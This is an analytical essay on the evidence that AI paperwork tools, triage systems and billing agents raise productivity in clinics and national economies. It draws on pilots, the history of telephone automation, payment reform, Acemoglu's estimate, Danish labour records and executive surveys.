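The argument for redesign cannot be tested if its supporters blame every failure on too little redesign. They should say in advance which tools need it, because some technologies have had large effects with little reorganisation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, point out that farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly without dramatically changing how they farmed, and that vaccines and antibiotics greatly improved public health without significant changes in medical practice.

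Researchers could test the claim by randomly assigning similar clinics to get a tool, a redesign, both or neither. Suppose patients wait 60 days with neither, 58 with the tool alone and 40 with the redesign alone. If they wait 25 days with both, the tool saves 15 days in a redesigned clinic but only two in an ordinary one, as the argument predicts. If they wait 38 days with both, the tool saves two days either way, and the redesign accounts for the other 20 days saved. Most of the published cases are before-and-after studies of clinics that introduced both at once, so they can't distinguish between these results.

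### Approval during the visit

Several companies are trying to settle prior authorisation while the patient is still in the room. Their software compares the doctor's record of the visit with the insurer's rules and identifies what is missing. The Peterson Health Technology Institute gives the example of a doctor who requests 18 sessions of physiotherapy when the guideline supports 12. The software shows that 12 could be approved at once and lists the evidence the insurer would want for the other six.

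This changes the process more than a tool that drafts requests does, because it spares the coordinator a round of questions. The best-known result is the 88 percent fall in appeals in the Cleveland Clinic's pilot with Optum Rx. But the figure comes from the two organisations themselves, and a percentage alone doesn't show how much work disappeared, since a fall from 25 appeals to three would also be 88 percent.

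The main obstacle to copying the pilot elsewhere is that insurers have different rules. More than 5,000 procedure codes need approval from at least one of four large American insurers, but only 3 percent of them need it from all four. Insurers also define medical necessity differently, and two reviewers at the same insurer may disagree. If the insurers publish their rules, a language model can read all four sets faster than a clerk can, but the doctor still has to satisfy whichever set applies. The companies that make health-record software must also agree, since they control most of the screens on which doctors would see the answer.

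In Ruth's hypothetical timetable, instant approval would save her up to ten days, but if every patient got it, they would mostly wait longer for the cardiologist.

Insurers could instead drop the prior authorisation requirement for some treatments. Each request costs the insurer and the doctor a total of about $70. If one request in twenty stops a treatment, requiring approval saves money only when the treatment costs more than $1,400. This calculation leaves out the requests that doctors never make because they expect a refusal, and the harm when an insurer refuses something the patient needs. Estimates suggest that prior authorisation reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent, so insurers will want something in return for giving it up.

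Participants at the institute's January workshop suggested two alternatives to requiring approval before treatment. Insurers could review treatments afterwards but before paying, or they could let providers skip approval in return for a lower price. Reviewing afterwards would get patients treated sooner, but much of the paperwork would remain, and a hospital could find out only after treating a patient that nobody will pay. Skipping approval for a lower price would remove more of the work. Medicare's traditional programme, which has rarely required approval, is moving in the opposite direction by testing AI-assisted authorisation for a few services it considers prone to waste.

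### Sending every request through one door

Some English general practices have switched to "total triage", in which every request goes into one digital system before anyone offers an appointment. Digital Health's *Midlands GP surgery reduces ‘8am rush’ through online triage* describes a practice with 54,000 patients, who complete an online assessment that is meant to direct them to the right care without staff input. The practice scheduled 82 percent of appointments immediately after the assessment.

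The Groves Medical Centre, south-west of London, introduced an AI triage system between October 2023 and February 2024. *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) summarises an independent, NHS-funded evaluation of the system. The wait for a pre-bookable appointment fell from 11 days to three, and same-day appointments fell by 69 percent. The practice also provided 8 percent more consultations a day without hiring anyone.

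That last figure makes the fall in waiting harder to interpret, because patients who would previously have been seen the same day may now wait three days. The average wait across all patients fell from 4.4 days to about 2.5 if 60 percent of appointments were same-day before the change, but stayed at a little over two days if 80 percent were. The change could still be an improvement, because many people who asked for a same-day appointment may only have wanted to avoid an 11-day wait. But a practice that copies the system should report the average wait across both kinds of appointment.

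Total triage also creates work. *Choreographing Triage*, a study of three NHS practices, found that receptionists enter requests that arrive by telephone or in person, and staff then hold them, sort them and pass them on. In *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice*, practice staff warned that unchecked demand could quickly overwhelm a system, so that urgent problems and vulnerable patients get lost among the requests. The average wait could fall even while these patients were being missed.

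*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access* describes a larger change at a hospital's outpatient psychiatry service in Ontario, which combined AI-assisted triage with online therapy. The wait for the service's general stream fell from about seven months to two, and the wait across all streams fell from about 14 months to 8.5. An intake call took about six minutes, whereas a nurse's intake had previously taken 45.

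Most of the new capacity probably came from the online therapy. The shorter intake saves about 39 minutes once per patient. For the patients with the mildest needs, therapists spent about 15 minutes on each online module instead of an hour in a face-to-face session, saving about 45 minutes per module. Over ten sessions that would be 450 minutes, more than eleven times the saving at intake. The service might therefore have shortened its list nearly as much with online therapy and an ordinary nurse.

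Electronic advice can keep patients out of the queue for a specialist. A GP sends the specialist a written question, and the answer may make a referral unnecessary. *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service* analysed 2,183 such questions in the Netherlands, where the median reply took one working day. Specialists answered 96 percent within five working days. The analysis left out 72 questions that they never answered, and including those lowers the figure to about 93 percent.

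A quick answer helps the GP's patient immediately, but the clinic's waiting list shrinks only if the advice replaces visits. The neurologists received a median of 15 questions a month. If half of those would otherwise have been referrals, the service kept nearly two patients a week off the list, which can matter a lot in a clinic that is almost full. If GPs would have settled most of the questions alone, the service gave the neurologists extra work without shortening the list.

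### Agents that run the whole process

AI agents can now carry out several steps in a row, for example preparing a bill, sending it, reading the insurer's reply and correcting the bill. They could in principle remove the handoffs between clerks as well as speed up each clerk's work.

Pennic (2026), in *Bain & Bessemer 2026 Scorecard Reveals Healthcare AI Delivers 3.5x ROI*, reports that autonomous agents in hospitals' billing work returned four times their cost. The scorecard comes from an investment firm and a consultancy, both of which benefit when hospitals buy AI. We also can't infer from a fourfold return that a hospital needed fewer staff. If an agent costs $100,000 and collects $400,000 more from insurers, the hospital gains, but its billing work may cost as much as before, and the extra money has come from the insurers.

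The share of cases an agent completes can also be misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 claims take a clerk five minutes each and the other ten take 45 minutes each. An agent that completes the 90 easy claims has handled 90 percent of the cases but done only half the work. A fair account would give the total cost per settled claim, including the cost of staff who handle exceptions and the insurer's costs.

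Few health systems seem ready to provide one. In a survey of more than 60 health-system technology leaders, summarised in the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *New CIO Report* (2026), only 4 percent, or two or three respondents, had scaled AI with measurable outcomes.

### Sixty years of telephone exchanges

Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and the telephone network also took decades to automate a single task, connecting calls. At first, operators connected every call by hand. Mechanical switches were invented in 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978.

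Feigenbaum and Gross found that connecting calls affected nearly everything else AT&T did. Telephone operators also wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. To replace them, the company needed new handsets, directories and billing methods, and sometimes new buildings. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, and they couldn't dial a name until engineers printed letters beside the numbers on the dial.

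The two economists' model explains why a firm may sensibly refuse to automate only one of two linked tasks. Suppose automating either task saves 10 cents per unit, and doing both the same way, by hand or by machine, saves another 15. If a unit would cost a dollar without these savings, it costs 85 cents with both tasks done by hand, 90 cents with one automated and 65 cents with both automated, leaving aside the price of the machines.

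But reorganisation explains only part of the 89 years. Until about 1917, the machines could not match operators for speed and accuracy. Once AT&T committed to the machines, dial service reached 32 percent of its network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Much of the remaining delay was in small towns, where an operator had few lines to connect and a machine saved little. The twenty years it took to convert most of the network are therefore a better guide than the full ninety. AI software is much quicker to install than a telephone exchange, but a small clinic may have the same problem as a small town, because it has to pay for a redesign out of savings on few patients.

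Telephone staff had good reasons to resist automatic switching. *Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, reports that most operators' jobs disappeared and that, although later generations of young women found other work, former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work a decade later. An organisation that wants staff to help redesign their own jobs may have to promise them retraining or a post. According to the Richmond Fed, managers in the Bell companies, as AT&T's system was known, also objected to automatic switching, on the grounds that it put more of the work onto the caller. Online triage does the same to patients, who fill in a form where they used to explain the problem to a receptionist.

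### Rules and payment

A federal rule requires several kinds of American insurer to offer an electronic connection for prior authorisation by January 1, 2027. A doctor's software can use the connection to check whether a treatment needs approval, find out which documents to send and receive the decision. The rule also gives insurers 72 hours to answer urgent requests and seven days to answer others. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the children's insurance programme and plans sold on the federal marketplace, but not the commercial plans that many employers buy, so it may not help Ruth.

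The connection should reduce phone calls, faxes and requests with missing documents. It doesn't make insurers' medical rules any more alike.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) also wants payment to change. Its October 2026 report sets out a plan for evidence, coverage, payment and the delivery of care, according to *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026). *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) reports PHTI's main argument about payment, which is that American insurers mostly pay for each visit or service, so AI has spread fastest in billing and other administration, where it brings in money. An AI tool that makes visits unnecessary reduces income.

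Suppose a visit costs a clinic $60 and the insurer pays $100. The clinic then redesigns the process so that a nurse using AI settles the same problem by message for $20. If the insurer pays nothing for messages, the clinic loses $20 instead of gaining $40. If the insurer pays $30 per message, the clinic gains $10 on each, and the insurer spends more than before once patients send more than about three messages for every visit they used to make. If the insurer pays a fixed $100 per patient, the clinic's gain doubles to $80.

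So a fixed payment rewards the redesign in this example, but PHTI thinks such payments still give too little incentive for the investment it needs. Whether the incentive is enough depends on how many cases an organisation handles. If the redesign costs $200,000 and saves $40 a case, it pays for itself after 5,000 cases, which might take a large group a few months and a small practice ten years. PHTI sees more promise in paying for outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure, though it concludes that no single method suits every use. An earlier summary, PHTI (2026), says that payments for clinical AI should be "deflationary", meaning they should reduce spending.

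Its April report also proposed cutting prices for practices whose billing levels suddenly rise, and eventually revaluing services to reflect how much work AI has taken over. Medicare could otherwise keep paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it, a problem raised in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026). The government's roadmap, published in November 2026, proposes outcome-based payments for AI-supported care of chronic illness, partly by expanding the existing ACCESS pilot.

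The case for changing payment first is that organisations won't redesign work at their own expense. In *We run AI care companies. Medicare should cut our prices*, Altchek (2026) proposes a five-year contract, starting with heart failure, in which the prices Medicare pays would fall every year and 20 percent of payment would depend on outcomes. Providers could choose their own mix of staff and AI and would keep whatever they saved beyond the price cuts. Altchek runs one of these companies, which would accept lower prices under the contract but gain a guaranteed market.

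Barr (2026) objects in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* that Medicare is already adding financial risk faster than many providers can build the data systems and skills to manage it. He blames this mismatch for much of the mixed record of earlier programmes that paid for results. Under Altchek's terms, a practice with $1 million in revenue and $50,000 left after costs would have $200,000 depending on outcomes, four times its margin. Medicare would also have to adjust the payments for how sick patients are, which would give practices another reason to record more diagnoses.

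The Groves and the Ontario clinic both redesigned their work outside the American payment system. English general practices get most of their income per registered patient, so they lose little when software or a nurse settles a problem without a visit. But many other practices on similar terms still can't keep up with demand, so paying per patient evidently isn't enough. Medicare could test how much payment matters by offering some practices the new contract, others money and staff to redesign their work, and others both. If practices with only the contract reorganise successfully, Altchek is right to put payment first. If they mostly lose money while those with help do well, Medicare should provide that help before exposing practices to the contract's financial risk.

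## Reading the figures for firms and whole economies

If AI drafting tools improve how organisations perform, the improvement should eventually show in firms' accounts and, with enough users, in national productivity. But a real gain in thousands of clinics can be too small to notice in national figures, so it helps to first estimate how large an effect to expect.

### From one task to a whole economy

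The usual rule comes from the economist Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978:

aggregate gain ≈ the activity's share of total cost × the proportional saving in its cost

If a country spends 1 percent of its resources on an activity and that activity becomes 10 percent cheaper, the country can produce as much as before with 0.1 percent fewer resources, which is a gain in total factor productivity.

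Take the 1.7 percent rise in visits that the JAMA study found among clinicians with scribes. Suppose every American clinician achieved it without extra staff or equipment, so that each visit cost about 1.7 percent less. In the official US health accounts, physician and clinical services make up about a fifth of health spending, and health spending is about 18 percent of GDP. The gain would be:

- 0.20 × 1.7 percent = 0.34 percent of health spending
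- 0.18 × 0.34 percent = 0.06 percent of GDP

In a $30 trillion economy, that gain is about $18 billion a year before licence fees. But only about a third of clinicians have access to a scribe, which reduces the gain to 0.02 percent of GDP. If those clinicians got access over three years, it would add less than 0.01 percentage points to annual growth.

Routine corrections to the data are much larger than this. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans had worked fewer hours than it had estimated, and raised its figure for annual productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. Over six years, that adds more than 1 percent to the level of productivity, roughly twenty times the effect of giving every clinician a scribe. The headline figure also covers only businesses, so it leaves out government and non-profit institutions, which run most academic medical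 centres.

Hulten's rule can also underestimate a tool's benefit. Suppose a discharge summary takes $20 of a doctor's time, but the patient waits three hours for it in a bed that costs $100 an hour. Applying the rule only to the cost of writing the summary would miss most of the benefit of removing the delay. The rule can overestimate the benefit too, because it assumes people put the saved time to productive use.

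### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

The best-known application of the rule to AI is a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as a product of four factors. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) and *contra acemoglu on ai* give most of the numbers he used:

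| Factor | Acemoglu's figure | Has AI progress overtaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can help with | 19.9% | Yes, it comes from a 2023 assessment |
| Share of that work where AI is worth its cost | 23% | Yes, models have become much cheaper to run |
| Labour's share of the cost | 0.57 | No |
| Saving in labour cost per task | About a quarter | Yes, later experiments found more |

Multiplying these gives about 0.65 percent. The last figure, which he based on experiments with early chatbots, is the one that reproduces his total.

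A later paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), tested newer models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It found an efficiency gain about three times as large as earlier aggregate estimates. Each year of progress in the best models also cut task time by 8 percent.

Tripling the efficiency gain doesn't necessarily triple the aggregate result. If a worker produces 75 percent more per hour, the labour cost of each unit falls by only 43 percent. With that figure and Acemoglu's other inputs, the ten-year gain is 1.1 percent. If, as an illustration, AI could also help with twice as much work and was worth its cost for twice the share of that work, the gain would be about 4.5 percent. The result is therefore sensitive to both assumptions. Aghion and Bunel used a similar framework in 2024 and estimated gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points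 a year.

*contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's whole economic effect but left out its most important channels. Adding up the savings on individual tasks misses the effect of faster research, for example. Carollo, Crane and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Reserve, point to AI's part in resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This omission matters less for judging paperwork tools, because writing referral letters faster is unlikely to lead to many discoveries.

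### Why productivity might fall first

A firm's measured productivity can fall while it learns to use a technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. The time staff spend redesigning their work is an investment, but the firm's accounts record only their wages. Output per worker therefore looks too low while the investment lasts. Later it looks too high, because the accounts show the extra output but not the investment that made it possible.

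For example, suppose a group of clinics has 100 staff and provides 40,000 visits a year. For two years, ten of the staff work on a redesign instead of their normal jobs, and visits fall to 36,000 a year. When the ten return to their jobs, the clinics provide 42,000 visits a year.

| | Visits per employee, as measured | Visits per employee, with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 400 |
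| Years 1 and 2 | 360 | 400 |
| Year 3 onwards | 420 | 412 |

Staff made 8,000 fewer visits because of the redesign. The right-hand column counts the redesign as output while staff were working on it, and as capital afterwards. If that capital has to earn 10 percent a year, 800 of the 2,000 extra annual visits are its return, and the other 1,200 are a true gain in efficiency.

In the first two years, these clinics would look just like clinics that had bought a useless tool and wasted ten people's time on it. To tell them apart, somebody has to record how many hours staff spend on redesign and training. If output is flat and nobody is spending those hours, the organisation isn't on a J-curve. The clinics should also decide in advance when they expect to see gains. In this example, visits per employee should pass 400 in year three, and the extra visits should make up for the lost ones by the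 end of year six.

Researchers can compare organisations that adopted a tool at different times, because on a J-curve the early adopters should recover first. But the comparison has to include organisations that later dropped the tool. Suppose ten firms adopt a tool, and productivity rises by 4 percent in five of them and falls by 4 percent in the other five. If the five with falling productivity then drop the tool, the average gain among remaining users rises from zero to 4 percent, although no firm's productivity has changed further. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2026) that some firms had abandoned their AI trials. Those firms may have judged the tools correctly, or they may have stopped before the investment paid off.

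The Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, thinks some firms are in the dip. In an interview reported in Chinese by 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, he sorted firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen no benefit yet. Most haven't used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and become much more productive. These are his impressions rather than measurements, but if he is right, the average effect should grow as more firms learn.

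### Danish workers and their tax records

Most studies of AI at work have to rely on what people say about it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, also used official records. Working with Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including office clerks, accountants, teachers and software developers. They invited 115,000 workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. They linked the answers to monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched.

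Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 70 percent of users said they saved some time, and 15 percent said they saved more than an hour on days they used one. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, put the average saving at 3 percent of working time. Most users (85 percent) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, about 30 percent spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. The Korean survey's authors, by contrast, thought that workers mostly used the time for leisure on the job.

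Using difference-in-differences, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on pay or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. They also found no effect for daily users or for people who reported saving more than an hour a day. Users earned more than similar non-users, by 9 percent if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 percent if not, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. Among users, 97.7 percent said that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

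The workers' productivity may still have risen. If people became 3 percent more productive and employers passed on a third of the gain, pay would rise by 1 percent, which the study could easily miss. The researchers couldn't measure output because the company accounts available to them ended in 2022. Recorded hours may also stay the same when a salaried clerk finishes the day's work early.

The staffing result is more informative. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots employed as many people as they would have otherwise, again to within about 2 percent. Jobs for people aged 22 to 25 became scarcer in several of the 11 occupations, but no more so at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that these workplaces could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. This comparison would not capture firms that held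 back on hiring because they expected AI to improve.

The records did show that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support and, to some extent, office clerking. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but people who had just changed jobs may also have had more reason to try one.

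Chatbots also created new tasks for about 8 percent of users at workplaces with no AI initiatives and about 17 percent of users at workplaces with such initiatives. Reviewing AI output and checking that AI use followed the rules made up 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent had extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to pupils' use of AI.

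Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of a J-curve in this, since firms were putting effort into training and oversight without a visible return. But the effort looks small. Fitting AI into the workplace's routines made up 26 percent of the new AI-related tasks, so if about 17 percent of users had new tasks, fewer than one user in twenty was doing this work. That may be too little effort to hide a large gain, but it also suggests that few workplaces had seriously tried to reorganise.

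The study reports results for clerks and programmers separately and finds no significant effect on pay or staffing for either. The estimates for single occupations are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the two. All the results predate two years of rapid progress in AI, including agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves.

### What executives report

Surveys of firms are more recent and cover output directly. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked nearly 750 American finance chiefs between November 2025 and January 2026 how much AI had changed output per worker and, separately, revenue and employment.

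| AI's average effect | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives reported it | +1.8% | +3.0% |
| Output per worker, implied by revenue and employment | +0.6% | +1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap is probably due to delay, because the gain reported for 2025 is the same size as the one that revenue and employment imply for 2026. But the same executives forecast the 2026 figure. If they overestimated the benefit in 2025, they may well have overestimated it for 2026 too. Asking them again after 2026 would help settle this.

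Few firms had a measurable gain, which the averages don't show. In at least three quarters of firms, the changes in revenue and employment implied no increase in output per worker in 2025. The survey was too coarse to detect small effects, because executives chose from ranges such as "little to no change" and 1 to 5 percent, which the researchers counted as 0 and 3 percent. Still, the pattern fits Furman's guess that a minority of firms account for most of the benefit.

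The gains were most closely associated with firms wanting to develop better products or reach customers more effectively, rather than to cut costs, so they don't seem to come mainly from cheaper paperwork. Some of those customers may have come from rivals, and a hospital's revenue can also rise through higher bills.

The survey does separate clerical work from other work when it covers staffing. Executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, with cuts at large firms and slight growth at small ones. But they expected routine clerical jobs, which made up 19 percent of staff at the average firm, to fall by more than 2 percentage points as a share of employment over three years. They also described office and administrative support more often than any other kind of work as something AI would replace rather than enhance. These forecasts are the survey's clearest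 sign that savings on paperwork may lead to savings on staff.

A larger survey, reported in *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, found smaller effects. It asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that about 70 percent of firms in these countries had adopted AI. Yet nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

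The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, with output up 0.8 percent and employment down 0.7 percent. About half of the expected gain would come from employing fewer people. Employees expected the opposite, that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. The American finance chiefs expected a larger gain in 2026 alone than these executives expected over three years, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either forecast.

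Some researchers have compared firms' accounts instead of asking executives. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites a study in which German firms using AI were more productive. In another study, firms that hired more people with AI skills grew faster, mainly through new products, and the gains were concentrated among larger firms. Both studies used data from before ChatGPT, when AI mostly meant prediction software built by specialists, so they provide little evidence about tools that draft letters. Productive firms may also be quicker to adopt AI, as Humlum and Vestergaard found in Denmark.

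The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they tell investors about productivity improvements. That may reflect real gains, but executives also know that investors like to hear about AI.

### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

American productivity has grown unusually fast, but unevenly. Output per hour in the business sector outside farming grew at an annual rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025. A year later the rate was 3.6 percent, and only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1 percent over the year between those quarters, so the three quarters in between must have averaged an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent. Because the rate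 varies so much, people can pick a quarter to support the claim that AI has transformed the economy or the claim that it has done nothing.

Economists at the Federal Reserve doubt that AI explains much of the pickup in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, partly because growth had mostly picked up before generative AI spread. Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all at the time of the analysis, mainly June 2026. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting effects later. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* also reports that most studies of the whole economy have found limited evidence of an effect, and suggests that it may be too early to see one.

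Causes other than AI can explain much of the growth in productivity. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of it to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour. If a warehouse buys more forklifts, or uses the ones it has for more of the day, each worker moves more boxes without AI. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that weak hiring may be holding productivity back, but weak hiring could also raise it for a while if firms get more work out of their existing staff.

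Total factor productivity helps to separate these explanations because it leaves out the effect of extra equipment. Most firms subscribe to AI rather than buying equipment for it, so gains from drafting tools should appear mainly in this measure. In July, before the strong third quarter, the economist Ilian Mihov told 冯 that total factor productivity did not explain growth in 2024 and 2025, and that by his calculations it had fallen in 2026. If he is right, AI's effect has been small or something else has cancelled it out.

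Furman is more optimistic, but he doesn't claim a large effect either. In the same article, he estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity grew 2.1 percent a year over that period, or about 14 percent in total, so AI's share would be less than a twentieth. Half a point is already three quarters of the most that Acemoglu expected in ten years, although the two figures measure slightly different things. In November, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman still called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

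He finds a clearer effect on spending. In his simulation, data-centre construction and the accompanying rise in share prices had together raised American GDP by about 0.6 percent. This is ten times the gain from giving every clinician a scribe, but it comes from people buying more rather than from offices or hospitals getting more done with the same staff. A rise in GDP during an AI boom is therefore poor evidence that the tools work.

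National figures can't separate clerical uses of AI from coding, but figures for single industries help a little. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software companies, so AI that writes code may well be responsible. The growth may also partly reflect the success of companies that sell AI, which Carollo and colleagues say now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Under either explanation, the growth isn't evidence about AI's effect on paperwork such as referral letters.

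To measure the effect of cutting paperwork, researchers would need to look at industries with a lot of paperwork and few programmers, such as insurance offices and medical practices. They should count settled claims and completed visits rather than revenue, which higher bills can inflate.
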